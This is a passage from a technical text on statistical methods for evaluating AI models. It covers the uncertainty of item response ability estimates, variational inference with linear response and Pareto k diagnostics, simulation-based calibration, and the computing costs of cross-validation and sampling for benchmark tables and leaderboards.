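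A claim about new benchmarks would be less certain, because these items come from only 11 benchmarks. PSN-IRT's intervals don't include that added uncertainty, because the model treats answers as independent once ability and item parameters are known.

The rankings were also highly repeatable. Zhou and colleagues split their test answers into two halves, each with only about 4,200 answers per model, and estimated abilities separately from each half. PSN-IRT ordered all 66 pairs of models the same way both times.

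The paper's ability estimates allow a more direct check. The lowest is −7.43 and the 75th percentile is 3.47, so the lowest model is at least 10.9 below each of the top three. Only two pairs were separated in total, so the lowest model was not separated from at least one of these three. Under a normal posterior, a gap this large can remain unclear only if the standard deviation of the difference is at least 6.6. At least one of the two models must then have an ability with a standard deviation of 3.3 or more.

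The data imply much less uncertainty. Spagliardi and colleagues use the standard formula for the error of an ability estimate, one over the square root of the total Fisher information. At the highest ability, 12% of the 29,309 items have information of at least 0.0001 each, so the total is at least 0.35. The standard deviation is therefore at most 1.7 when the item parameters are fixed, as they were in this fit. At the lowest ability, the same calculation gives at most 1.1. Even at these upper limits, the lowest model would be more than five standard deviations below each of the top three.

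The true values are probably far smaller than these limits. Multiplying the average information for each benchmark in Zhou and colleagues by its number of items, then adding the results, gives about 27, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a different fit with its own ability scale, but it suggests some of the intervals could be ten times too wide.

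### Where the extra width could come from

The paper doesn't report the prior variance or how it simplified the curvature matrix, so the cause is uncertain. When discrimination and difficulty varied together, ten times as much fitting data didn't improve calibration. If the data determined the width of that posterior, the extra data should have made it about a third as wide, which would have changed the predictions. The prior or the simplified curvature may therefore have determined the width instead, and the ability fit could have the same problem.

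The prior alone could easily be that wide. If each of the 128 weights has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the features have a typical size of 0.5, the prior standard deviation of an ability is √(128 × 0.25), or 5.7. An approximation that underweighted the data would leave much of that width in the posterior.

The reference to more fitting data also means that at least one fit used at most a tenth of the available answers. If the final ability fit used only a subset without scaling it up, that would also make its intervals too wide.

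Uncertainty in the item parameters is less likely to justify the headline claim. The ability fit ignores this uncertainty, which therefore can't have caused these intervals. A full posterior would include it, but part of it affects only the zero point and unit of the ability scale, and shifting or stretching the whole scale changes the abilities without changing the order of the models.

### Good predictions with the wrong intervals

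A calibration error of 0.05 measures how well answers are predicted, and those predictions can be insensitive to the width of the ability intervals, so it may be only weak evidence for the ability posterior. On an item with a = 1.3, b = −0.8, and no guessing or ceiling, a model with an ability of 3.5 succeeds 99.6% of the time and one with an ability of 6.8 succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. Held-out answers to such items therefore provide little evidence about whether an ability interval should be narrow or several units wide.

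Intervals that are too wide can even improve predictions. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a regression that wrongly assumed constant noise. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. They then widened the approximate posterior step by step, and the version that predicted new data best had an interval from −0.29 to 1.99, because the extra width compensated for the error in the noise model. This interval was five times as wide as the exact one and included zero, so an analyst who chose it for its predictions would have missed a clear effect.

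The same thing may have happened here. PSN-IRT treats item parameters learned from 12 answers as exact, which makes its predictions overconfident. Very uncertain abilities would pull those predictions towards 50% and partly correct the overconfidence, which would explain why the log loss improved from 0.285 to 0.258 when ability varied. A standard deviation of only 0.2 would have changed the predictions very little. On an item with a = 1.3, it would lower a predicted success rate of 98.2% to about 98.1%.

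### Comparisons that would settle it

The first check is to compute the posterior for each model's ability on a grid of values, which requires no sampling. With the item parameters fixed, each ability is a single unknown, so the grid gives its posterior almost exactly. Twelve grids of 1,000 points require about 350 million evaluations of the formula, which a laptop can do in seconds to minutes. If the grids separate most of the 66 pairs of models, the Laplace approximation is the problem.

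Sampling would then show how much the uncertainty in the item parameters matters. An evaluator could take 1,000 random items and use NUTS to fit all the abilities and item parameters together, a total of 4,012 unknowns. The discriminations should be positive to fix the direction of the scale, and the abilities should have a standard normal prior to fix its unit. The evaluator would then fit the Laplace approximation to the same items and compare the two methods' probabilities that each model is better than each other model. Unlike the widths of the intervals, these probabilities don't depend on the unit of ability.

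If converged MCMC chains also leave nearly all pairs unclear, including pairs of a weak and a strong model, the headline claim would be right. Zhou and colleagues have already fitted the four-parameter model to these benchmarks by MCMC. If their chains converged and they kept the draws, counting how often each model ranks above each of the others would answer much of this question without a new run.

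## Correcting and checking a variational fit

A variational fit can be wrong because the optimiser stopped before reaching the best member of the approximating family, or because even the best member differs from the posterior. Better optimisation removes only the first error. Evaluators can address the second by correcting the mean-field variances after the fit, using a method called linear response, and by running diagnostics to check whether the result is usable.

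### Errors that come from default settings

Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026), in *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, tested three Python packages on a problem with one unknown and a normal posterior. The approximating family contains the exact answer, so any error must come from the optimisation. PyMC's defaults are one random draw per step and an optimiser called windowed Adagrad. With these settings, the standard deviation settled about 5% too high and stayed there for millions of iterations. Either using 100 draws per step or switching to Adam, another common optimiser, removed the bias. NumPyro and TensorFlow Probability, both run with Adam, showed only small oscillations around the right value.

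A 5% error is small next to the mean-field errors in the eight-domain example, but other defaults can cause bigger problems. TensorFlow Probability doesn't transform bounded quantities unless the user specifies it. When Andersen and colleagues fitted a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1, such as a success rate, the normal approximation drifted out of that range and the ELBO became undefined, but the software raised no error. PyMC starts every run from the same point, so an evaluator who repeats a fit to look for other solutions has to supply new starting points. PyMC also stops after 10,000 iterations by default, whether or not the estimates have settled.

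### Thirty fixed draws

Giordano and colleagues remove the randomness from the optimisation. Ordinary ADVI estimates the ELBO from new random draws at every step. Their *deterministic ADVI* (DADVI) generates 30 standard normal draws z₁, …, z₃₀ once, keeps them, and maximises

Σ_d log σ_d + (1/30) Σ_n log p(y, m + σ z_n)

where m and σ hold the mean and standard deviation of every unknown, d runs over the unknowns and n over the draws. Up to a constant, this is the ELBO with its average over q replaced by an average over 30 points.

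Because the draws never change, the objective is an ordinary function with a definite peak. A second-order optimiser, which uses the function's curvature as well as its slope, can find that peak precisely. It needs no hand-tuned step sizes and can stop when the slope is close to zero. Each step takes 30 evaluations of the posterior density instead of one, but a computer can run them in parallel.

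However, the peak depends on which 30 draws came up. For a normal posterior, the choice of draws typically moves each fitted mean by about 0.18 mean-field standard deviations (1/√30). Giordano and colleagues give a formula for estimating this error after the fit. Its estimates were accurate with 32 or more draws but too small with 8 or 16. If the error is large enough to change a decision, the evaluator should refit with more draws.

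Giordano and colleagues prove that the number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of unknowns if a model has a few shared unknowns and many local ones that are linked only through the shared ones. Classical optimisation theory suggests that it must grow in proportion to the number of unknowns, which would make 30 draws far too few for a large benchmark. A Rasch model of the MMLU-Pro table has the structure described in the theorem, because its 48 abilities are shared and each of its 12,257 difficulties affects only the answers to one item. The theorem has further conditions, including that every item must carry information about the shared unknowns.

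### Linear response

Linear response recovers variances and correlations by measuring how the fitted means react to a small change in the posterior. Suppose we multiply the posterior by exp(tθ_j), which favours larger values of θ_j when t is positive, and rescale it to add up to one. The mean of another unknown θ_i is then

E_t[θ_i] = E[θ_i exp(tθ_j)] / E[exp(tθ_j)]

where the averages on the right are over the original posterior. Differentiating with respect to t and setting t to zero gives

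E[θ_i θ_j] − E[θ_i] E[θ_j] = Cov(θ_i, θ_j)

The covariance is therefore the rate at which the mean of θ_i changes as the tilt increases. When i = j, this rate is the variance of θ_i.

This is exact but requires the true posterior means. Linear response uses the means of the variational fit instead, because these are usually much more accurate than its variances. If the posterior is normal with precision matrix A, its log density is −½θᵀAθ + bᵀθ plus a constant, and its mean is A⁻¹b. A mean-field fit gets this mean right. Tilting adds t to the j-th entry of b, which moves the mean by t times the j-th column of A⁻¹. A⁻¹ is the posterior covariance, so linear response recovers the covariance exactly. With DADVI this holds for any set of draws, because the draws shift the means by an amount that doesn't depend on b.

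The centred form of the eight-domain example shows where the missing variance comes from. If the domain levels θ_j stayed fixed, a tilt of t on the overall level μ would move μ by 0.005t, where 0.005 is its mean-field variance. But partial pooling moves each θ_j by 80% of any change in μ, and μ in turn moves by as much as the average of the θ_j. The total movement D in μ therefore satisfies D = 0.8D + 0.005t, which gives D = 0.025t. The corrected variance is 0.025, so the standard deviation is 0.158, which matches the true posterior, compared with 0.071 in the uncorrected fit.

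In practice, the evaluator doesn't have to refit the model for each tilt. The curvature of the objective at its peak determines how the peak moves, so one fit is enough. For two quantities f and g,

Cov(f, g) ≈ (∇E_q[f])ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇E_q[g]

where the gradients are with respect to m and log σ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative objective. This requires a fit that sits precisely at a peak. Ordinary ADVI only hovers near one, so the correction isn't valid there.

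For the Rasch model of MMLU-Pro, H has 24,610 rows and about 600 million entries. Giordano and colleagues avoid inverting such matrices by solving one system of equations for each quantity of interest, using an iterative method that never stores H. An evaluator who wants intervals for 48 abilities would need to solve only 48 systems.

### Tests against NUTS on real data

Giordano and colleagues compared several methods on 57 real-data models, taking long NUTS runs as the truth.

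| Model | Unknowns | NUTS run time |
|---|---|---|
| 53 textbook regressions | 2–176 (median 5) | 15 s to 16 min (median 39 s) |
| Effects of microcredit in seven trials | 124 | 9 h 57 min |
| Bird species at 1,387 sites | 1,884 | 4 h 11 min |
| Ranking of tennis players | 5,014 | 57 min |
| US presidential election polls | 15,098 | 10 h 43 min |

The number of unknowns is a poor predictor of sampling time. The microcredit model took ten times as long as the tennis model, though it had only a fortieth as many unknowns, so having thousands of parameters is not enough reason to rule out NUTS.

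DADVI was faster than the stochastic variational methods on most models, even including the time for linear response. The exceptions were the bird model and a few of the textbook regressions. The stochastic methods often stopped too early by their own criteria or reached the iteration limit without converging.

The team measured errors in units of the NUTS standard deviation. All the methods estimated posterior means about equally well. RAABBVI, a stochastic method with automatic step sizes, was the best on average, but some of its means were off by up to a hundred standard deviations in cases where DADVI's were fairly accurate. Whenever DADVI was badly wrong, RAABBVI was too, which suggests that those errors came from the mean-field family.

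Standard deviations from linear response were almost always better than the uncorrected mean-field ones. On the textbook regressions, they were even better than those from full-rank ADVI, which can represent correlations directly but is hard to optimise. These results cover only posteriors that NUTS could sample in reasonable time, so they are weaker evidence for models where sampling fails.

### Ranking tennis players and chatbots

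The tennis model is the closest of these to AI evaluation. It is a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every player i a rating r_i and sets

P(i beats j) = logistic(r_i − r_j)

Leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers use the same formula. The tennis data contain 164,936 professional matches played since 1969 among 5,013 players. Giordano and colleagues applied linear response to the predicted results of 20 randomly chosen match-ups.

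Correlations matter here because many players never met. The data connect a champion of the 1970s to one of the 2010s only through chains of other opponents, and an error in any link shifts the ratings of a whole generation together. A mean-field fit does not capture these shared shifts.

Chatbot rankings can have the same problem. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 older and 50 newer chatbots of similar strength, with standard normal priors on their ratings. Each has 20,000 votes against others in its own group, but only 100 votes in total compare an older chatbot with a newer one. Mean-field inference gives the difference between one older and one newer chatbot a standard deviation of 0.02 in log-odds, when the correct value is 0.14. If the newer chatbot has an estimated lead of 0.1, or an expected 52.5% of votes, the mean-field 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.14 and the correct one from −0.18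 to 0.38. The mean-field standard deviations for differences within a group would be almost exactly right. Linear response should correct those for differences between groups, because the posterior is close to normal with this many votes.

Sampling may also be practical for such a leaderboard. NUTS took under an hour on the tennis model, which has fifty times as many ratings, and the leaderboard's likelihood depends only on the number of wins for each pair, not on the individual votes.

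### Why fixed draws fail for full-rank families

Fitting a full-rank normal with DADVI can't replace the correction when there are more unknowns than draws, because the fixed objective then has no maximum. Take two unknowns and a single draw z₁. A full-rank fit places its one test point at m + Rz₁, where R is a matrix that controls the width and tilt of q. The optimiser can stretch R indefinitely in the direction perpendicular to z₁ without moving the test point. The likelihood and prior at that point stay the same while the term that rewards spread goes to infinity.

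A mean-field fit with 30 draws avoids this because each σ scales one coordinate of every draw. Increasing any σ spreads all 30 draws out along its coordinate, and the posterior density at those draws eventually falls.

A full-rank fit of the MMLU-Pro example, which has 12,305 unknowns, would need at least 12,305 draws. Giordano and colleagues don't settle whether the required number of draws grows with the number of unknowns or with its square. They expect the same failure in other very flexible families, such as normalizing flows. Full-rank ADVI with new draws at every step doesn't fail in this way, but it took too much computation for the three largest models in their tests.

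### How often do default optimisers work?

In *Large-scale empirical tuning and comparison of default optimizers for variational inference*, Campbell, Huggins and colleagues (2026) ran 56 optimisers on 1,092 problems built from 146 posteriors with up to about 10,000 unknowns. For each posterior, they tried finding the peak and fitting a mean-field normal, a full-rank normal, and a neural network that can take more complex shapes. Most of the posteriors also had a version that used random subsets of the data. They ran each optimiser for five minutes with each of nine step sizes and chose the best-ranked step size as that optimiser's default.

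No default worked well on every problem. Adam with a step size of 10⁻⁴ was perhaps the best single choice, but it reached the best ELBO on only 5% to 8% of the problems and was among the top ten on about 35%. Most optimisers failed on more than a fifth of problems of at least one type.

A run counted as a failure only if it crashed, ran out of time or memory, or didn't clearly improve on its starting value. A run that improved a little and then got stuck counted as a success, so the share of fits that were far from the best solution may be higher than the failure rate.

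Campbell and colleagues recommend running five optimisers in parallel and keeping the best result. The five are Adam with step sizes of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, the newer methods DoWG and Lion, and a fixed-draw method similar to DADVI. This combination rarely failed and was consistently close to the best of all 56. It also did well on six harder problems that the team had not used for tuning.

Fixed-draw methods did surprisingly well on everything except the neural networks, even for full-rank normals. Unlike DADVI, these versions start with one draw and double the number whenever a larger set would give a clearly different step. In practice this avoided the breakdown described above, but it is not guaranteed to.

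The study compared optimisers only on how well they optimised. The top-ranked optimiser can still return a mean-field fit whose intervals are half the correct width.

### Why the ELBO can't certify a fit

Because the log evidence is unknown, the ELBO can't show how close a fit is to the posterior. An ELBO that has stopped rising is also weak evidence of a good fit. Yao and colleagues used ADVI to fit a linear regression with 100 coefficients to 10,000 simulated observations. With the recommended default, ADVI stopped when the relative change in the ELBO fell below 0.01, and the fit was far from the posterior. With a threshold of 0.00001, the fit was usable. Even a real improvement in the ELBO may not improve the estimates. The stochastic methods that Giordano and colleagues tested often reached a better ELBO than DADVI without giving better means or standard deviations.

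### Pareto k

Yao and colleagues propose a check based on importance sampling, which also corrects the fit when the approximation is close enough:

1. Draw S values from q, for example 4,000.
2. For each draw, compute the importance ratio r = p(y, θ)/q(θ). If q equals the posterior, all the ratios are the same. A very large ratio means that q gives too little probability to a plausible region.
3. Take the largest ratios, 190 of them for 4,000 draws, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This is a standard model for the tail of a distribution, and its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is.

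*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) explains what k implies for the weighted averages. If k is below 0.5, the ratios have a finite variance and the averages converge quickly. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the averages are still usable if the largest ratios are replaced with the values expected from the fitted Pareto distribution. Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical. In the paper's simulations, the variance of the estimates fell roughly as S^(−0.87) at k = 0.5 and as S^(−0.6) at k = 0.7. At these rates, halving the error takes about 5 times as many draws at k = 0.5 and 10 times as many at k = 0.7, compared with 4 times as many for independent draws from the posterior.

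These thresholds tell an evaluator whether reweighting will work, not whether the original intervals are right. If both the posterior and q are normal with the same mean, k has a simple theoretical value:

k = 1 − (smallest ratio of approximate to true variance)

where the smallest ratio is over all weighted sums of the unknowns. A fit with k just below 0.5 could therefore have an interval based on half the correct variance, with only 83% coverage. So even when k is good, an evaluator should report intervals from the reweighted draws, as Yao and colleagues recommend.

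In the eight-domain example with 25 tasks per domain, the formula gives a k of 0.89 for the centred form and 0.45 for the non-centred one. With 400 tasks, the values swap. Unlike the ELBO, k doesn't depend on any constant that changes with the form of the model, so it is a safe way to choose between the two forms.

Yao and colleagues tested the check on several models, including logistic regressions with increasingly correlated predictors. As the correlation increased, the mean-field fit got worse and k rose. Accuracy on new data also rose, because correlation made prediction easier, so an analyst who looked only at predictions would have thought the fit was improving. When k was above 0.7, no estimate was reliable, with or without reweighting.

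A harder test used gene measurements to classify 72 leukaemia patients. With 7,129 measurements per patient, the data are nearly as lopsided as a table of 48 AI models and 12,257 questions. ADVI took a few minutes and sampling took hours, but k was 9.8. The posterior for some coefficients had two peaks, and ADVI had found only one.

Computing a separate k for each unknown can mislead. In the centred eight-schools fit, k for the whole posterior was 1.00, but the values for the individual schools were very small. They missed the error in the school intervals, which were too wide, because k detects only regions where q has too little probability.

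### High dimensions and the supernova study

k gets worse as the number of unknowns grows, which is the most serious practical objection to it. Vehtari and colleagues used approximations that were slightly shifted and slightly too narrow, with 1 to 64 unknowns. Importance sampling eventually failed in every case, because small errors in each unknown multiply.

A large item response model would almost certainly fail the check for this reason. If its 12,305 unknowns were independent and the fit made each standard deviation 10% too small, the 95% intervals would still have 92% coverage, which is good enough for many purposes. But the log importance ratios would have a standard deviation of about 15, so a draw one standard deviation above the mean log ratio would get about three million times the weight of a draw at the mean. With any realistic number of draws, the estimated k would be far above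 0.7.

Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem with far fewer unknowns in *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*. They estimate the distances of exploding stars from their changing brightness, using a model with 28 unknowns per star. On a laptop processor, NUTS took 3 hours 48 minutes for 157 stars on four cores, and a full-rank variational fit took 27 minutes on one. For a slightly modified normal family, they compared each star's k with the gap between the variational and sampled distances. The two seemed unrelated, so they concluded that k was not effective for judging their distance estimates. They also cite Huggins and colleagues (2020), who found that k doesn't always track the quality of an approximation.

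This is a fair objection to using k as a test of one estimate, but it doesn't show that k mismeasures the fit to the posterior as a whole. In BayeSN, 24 of the 28 unknowns describe leftover variation in the star's light, and a poor fit to those can raise k without affecting the distance. There was also little error for k to predict, because the distances agreed closely with those from sampling. On simulated stars, the median difference was about a hundredth of a standard deviation or less. Uzsoy and colleagues compared k only with point estimates, so their result is weak evidence about interval widths.

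A low k can also be misleading. If the posterior has two well-separated peaks and every draw from q lands in one of them, the ratios can be almost constant. Yao and colleagues give an example where q misses 20% of the posterior but k is still 0.

### Checking the centre with simulated data

The second check from Yao and colleagues looks at one quantity at a time. It is a form of *simulation-based calibration*:

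1. Draw true values for all the unknowns from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from these values, as large as the real one.
3. Fit the model to it by variational inference.
4. Record what share of the approximate posterior lies below the true value.
5. Repeat many times, for example 1,000.

If the fits were exact, the recorded shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Variational fits rarely produce this even spread, because intervals that are too narrow push the shares towards both ends. Yao and colleagues therefore test only whether the shares are symmetric around 0.5. If the shares pile up near 0, the method tends to overestimate the quantity.

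In the linear regression with 100 coefficients, the two coefficients that Yao and colleagues examined passed the symmetry test, but the estimated noise level was too high on average. The coefficients' shares clustered at both ends, which showed that their variances were too small. A result like this supports using linear response to correct the variances. Yao and colleagues object that the correction relies on the fitted means being unbiased, which a single fit can't establish, but the symmetry test provides at least partial evidence that they are.

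The test worked better than k for the supernovae. Across 1,000 simulated stars, the variational estimates of distance were centred on the true values, while the estimates of dust were slightly too high. The Laplace approximation was inaccurate for all three quantities tested.

The test is limited because it averages over everything the prior allows. In the leukaemia model, one coefficient passed because its prior was symmetric and the errors cancelled out across simulations, yet ADVI badly underestimated it on the real data. The simulated data also follow the model perfectly, which real data may not. For an AI benchmark, an evaluator could reduce the averaging problem by simulating from abilities and difficulties close to the fitted ones instead of from a broad prior. The same simulations also measure coverage, which is usually what the evaluator most wants to know.

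### A sequence of checks

An evaluator who has to rely on a variational fit could work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Fit the model with fixed draws, or with the five optimisers from Campbell and colleagues, from about ten random starting points. Compare the estimates as well as the ELBOs. With stochastic gradients, use at least 100 draws per step, as Andersen and colleagues advise. Agreement between runs shows that the optimisation worked, but all the runs share the same approximating family and therefore the same errors in the variances.
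2. Compute linear response standard deviations for the quantities that will be reported, such as differences between models. If they are much larger or smaller than the mean-field ones, use the corrected values. The correction describes the posterior around one peak, so it can't reveal another peak, and it can be wrong when the posterior is far from normal.
3. Compute k. If it is below 0.7, reweight the draws and report the reweighted intervals. With a few hundred unknowns or fewer, it makes sense to draw from a normal distribution with the linear response covariance, since that is the approximation the evaluator will actually use. A high k in a model with thousands of unknowns may be a false alarm about the quantity of interest, and a low k doesn't rule out a missed peak.
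4. Simulate 100 or more data sets, refit each one, and check the centre and coverage for the same quantities. If the true coverage is 95%, the estimate from 100 data sets has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to detect intervals of half the correct width. The simulations can't detect that the statistical model itself is wrong, for example because it treats near-copies of a question as independent.
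5. Run NUTS on a random subset of the items and compare the two fits, as suggested earlier for the Laplace approximation. This is the only one of these checks that compares the fit with an accurate posterior for real data. It can miss errors that appear only at full size, such as those of the non-centred form, which grow with the number of tasks per domain.

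## Repeated cross-validation: what each method costs

Cross-validation tests a model on data that it hasn't seen. In *K-fold* cross-validation, an analyst splits the data into K parts, called folds, fits the model to all but one, and scores its predictions for the fold left out. The analyst repeats this for every fold. With ten folds, the analyst fits the model ten times, so the speed of the inference method matters more than in a single analysis.

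In AI evaluation, "repeated cross-validation" covers two practices. An evaluator can hold out some of the results, such as an agent's passes and fails on a fifth of the tasks, and check whether a statistical model fitted to the other results predicts them. This requires no new runs of the agent. A developer can also hold out some of the training data (a fold), retrain the AI system on the rest and measure its accuracy on the held-out fold. The developer then uses Bayesian inference only at the end, to compare the fold results of different systems.

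### Predicting held-out tasks from a capability profile

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, hold out results. They introduce *measurement layouts*, which predict success by comparing an agent's capabilities with the demands of each task. Their first data set covers 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for a reward in a simulated 3D arena, and 69 tasks. In simplified form, the layout is

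P(success) = logistic(navigation ability − distance) × logistic(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

The two factors multiply, so an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from navigating well. The full version adds a left-right bias and a noise level, and treats a reward behind the agent as further away. Unlike in an item response model, each agent has its own fit, so adding an agent to the study doesn't change the other agents' profiles.

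Burden and colleagues fitted the layouts with NUTS, using two chains with 1,000 retained draws each. In each of 15 rounds, they held out a random 20% of the tasks and ran one fit for each of the 68 agents, for a total of 1,020 fits. They scored the predictions with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the layout's predictions scored better than simply predicting the agent's overall success rate. They ran all of this on the free tier of Google Colab, a cloud notebook service, without a graphics processor.

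The formula may explain why the layout did no better for the strongest agents. Visual ability can't exceed 1.9, so even for the largest reward the second factor is at most logistic(1.9), or 87%, while several agents passed 99% of the tasks.

Burden and colleagues also tested the method on 30 artificial agents whose abilities they knew, using 2,188 tasks about *object permanence*, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. One team designed the agents, and another inferred their profiles without knowing the designs. On held-out tasks, the layout had a better Brier score than the success rate for 21 agents, the same score for four and a worse one for five. The layout's average score was 0.127, compared with 0.178 for the success rate.

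Accurate predictions didn't guarantee a correct profile. One agent could solve the basic navigation tasks and a task with three cups, but failed the other tests of object permanence. The layout predicted the agent's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the success rate. But it had no variable for the type of task, so its profile wrongly indicated that the agent struggled with platforms. Cross-validation can't detect this mistake when the held-out tasks have the same mix of features as the others.

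### Comparing systems that were retrained on each fold

When a developer retrains a system on every fold, the results are correlated because the training sets overlap. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, use the standard approximation that the correlation ρ is 1/K. If the differences in accuracy between two systems have a standard deviation of s over n fold results, the standard error of their mean is

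s √( 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ) )

One run of ten-fold cross-validation gives 0.46s. Ten runs with different splits give 0.35s, which narrows the interval by only 24% and takes ten times as much training. Infinitely many runs would give 0.33s. An analyst who treated the 100 results from ten runs as independent would report 0.10s, less than a third of the correct value.

Using several data sets helps more. Corani and colleagues assume that the true differences on the data sets come from a common Student's t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but allows for outliers. Partial pooling then improves the estimate for each data set. In a simulation with 50 data sets, it reduced the typical error from 1.9 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the true differences followed a distribution with two peaks.

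The model also estimates whether two systems are practically equivalent, which Corani and colleagues define as a difference of less than one point. On 54 real data sets, a signed-rank test found a significant difference between a decision-tree method and a slightly modified version, but the hierarchical model gave a probability of 1.00 for practical equivalence. That probability is the share of posterior draws in which equivalence is the *most likely* of three outcomes on a new data set, so it doesn't mean that equivalence is certain there. A draw counts even if it gives equivalence a probability of only 40% and each of the other outcomes 30%.

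Fitting the model in Stan took about three minutes on a laptop for 50 data sets with 100 fold results each. Producing those results requires 10,000 training runs, because both systems are trained on every fold. At one second per run, the training takes 2.8 hours, so a faster approximation to the posterior would save at most three minutes of nearly three hours. For a large language model, even ten training runs would usually be impractical.

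### A weekly schedule for 50 AI systems

Suppose an evaluator tracks 50 AI systems. Each week, the evaluator adds the latest results, refits an item response model to the whole table and runs ten-fold cross-validation, for a total of 11 fits.

Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) provide recent timings in *AI4BayesCode*. Their system uses a language model to turn a plain-language description of a Bayesian model into a working sampler. They compare these samplers with existing software on 133 models, six of which are item response models. The times are for one chain on an Apple M2 Max processor, with 20,000 warm-up draws and 20,000 retained draws.

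| Item response model | Stan | AI4BayesCode | Effective draws (Stan / AI4BayesCode) | Eleven Stan fits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school test | 12.5 s | 170 s | 5,428 / 5,475 | 2 min |
| 2PL with predictors of ability | 18.4 s | 108 s | 7,090 / 7,889 | 3 min |
| 2PL | 56.7 s | 7.7 s | 265 / 257 | 10 min |
| Hierarchical 2PL | 79.5 s | 555 s | 641 / 1,058 | 15 min |
| Rating scale | 242 s | 7.1 s | 3,471 / 1,823 | 44 min |
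| Partial credit | 415 s | 333 s | 3,791 / 5,024 | 76 min |

(The effective draws are for the worst-estimated parameter.)

With four chains running in parallel, even the plain 2PL model would have about 1,060 effective draws, well above the recommended 400. For tables of this size, sampling is easily fast enough for a weekly schedule.

The choice of sampler can matter as much as the choice between sampling and variational inference. AI4BayesCode produced effective draws 18 times as fast as Stan on the rating scale model, but was about four times slower on the hierarchical 2PL model. An evaluator who finds Stan too slow could therefore try another sampler before giving up accuracy for speed.

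If each system has its own model, as in a measurement layout, the schedule grows to 550 fits a week, which would take 2 to 63 hours at the Stan speeds above. A layout with few unknowns should be at the fast end of that range. With Corani and colleagues' model, comparing all 1,225 pairs of systems would take 61 hours at three minutes per pair, but comparing each system with a single baseline would take only two and a half hours.

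Larger tables can take much longer. In tests by Giordano and colleagues, NUTS took 57 minutes for the tennis rankings and 10 hours 43 minutes for the election polls. Eleven fits in a row would take about ten hours for the tennis model and about five days for the election model.

### Variational refits, warm starts and parallel chains

The variational fits by Dhar and colleagues took less than 23 seconds each on average, so 11 fits would take about four minutes on one core. But a careful evaluator would also start each fit from ten random points, which raises the time to 42 minutes, and fit 100 simulated data sets to check coverage, which adds another 38, for a total of 80 minutes. Sampling the 2PL model 11 times with four chains takes 42 core-minutes at the Stan speed above. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but for models of this size the checks can take more time than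 the approximation saves.

A *warm start* begins each fit from an earlier solution instead of a random point. Removing a tenth of the data typically moves an estimate by only a third of its standard error, so the full-data solution is a good starting point for every fold. If the optimiser stops too early, however, the fit still contains information from the held-out answers, and its predictions look better than they should. Warm starts also tend to return to the same peak, so they can't replace the random starts needed to find other solutions.

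Samplers can reuse earlier work too. A new chain can start from one of last week's draws and keep the tuned step size, which shortens the warm-up. The chain still has to reach the new posterior before its draws can be used. In the AI4BayesCode runs, the warm-up was half of all draws, so a warm start could at best nearly halve the time. The samplers that Zou and colleagues generate can accept changed data and continue from their current values, although the team designed this feature for combining samplers, not for repeated evaluation. If all chains start near the same peak of the old posterior, R-hat is less likely to reveal that they have missed another peak.

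Running chains in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the total computation and the posterior unchanged. The folds don't depend on one another, so 11 fits with four chains each can run on 44 cores at once. The whole weekly schedule then takes about as long as one chain, or roughly seven minutes for the slowest model in the table. If a core costs 5 cents an hour, the bill is about 25 cents. But more cores can't shorten a single chain, so the election model would still take almost 11 hours.

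### Leave-one-out prediction from a single fit

*Leave-one-out* cross-validation removes one observation at a time. For the MMLU-Pro table, with 48 models and 12,257 questions, this would take 588,336 refits. Magnusson, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for large data*, build on a method that needs only one. Removing an answer y_i from the data divides the posterior by the likelihood of that answer:

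p(θ | y without y_i) ∝ p(θ | y) / p(y_i | θ)

Draws from the full posterior can therefore stand in for draws from the reduced one if each gets a weight of 1/p(y_i | θ). With S draws, the predicted probability of the removed answer is

p(y_i | all other answers) ≈ S / Σ_s [ 1/p(y_i | θ_s) ]

For the model that passed 8 of 10 tasks, a uniform prior gives a full posterior of Beta(9, 3) and a 25% chance of failing the next task. Without one of the two failures, the posterior would be Beta(9, 2) and the chance would be 18.2%. The reweighting gives the same result, because 1/(1 − θ) averages 5.5 over the full posterior, and 1/5.5 is 18.2%.

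Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the answers gives the expected log predictive density. WAIC approximates the same quantity without removing anything:

WAIC = −2 ( Σ_i log(average of p(y_i | θ)) − Σ_i variance of log p(y_i | θ) )

The averages and variances are over the posterior draws, and the second sum is the penalty for complexity. A variational fit with the wrong spread gives the wrong penalty, which made WAIC unstable in the clustered regressions. In the ten-task example, the unpenalised sum is −5.07. WAIC's penalty lowers it to −5.93, and leave-one-out gives −5.96. The two methods agree in the limit of large data, but Magnusson and colleagues cite evidence that leave-one-out is more robust with finite data.

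Reweighting also calculates a diagnostic, Pareto k, for each removed answer, and a value above 0.7 means that the result for that answer may be unreliable. In the Beta example, k for removing a failure is one divided by the second parameter of the posterior, which gives 0.33 with two failures and 0.50 with one. With one failure and a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, it is 0.67, close to the limit. Reweighting is therefore less reliable when the removed answer is highly influential, such as the only failure in a safety test. If a few answers exceed the limit, the evaluator can refit the model once for each, leaving that answer out, and keep the reweighted results for the rest.

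### Removing a whole domain

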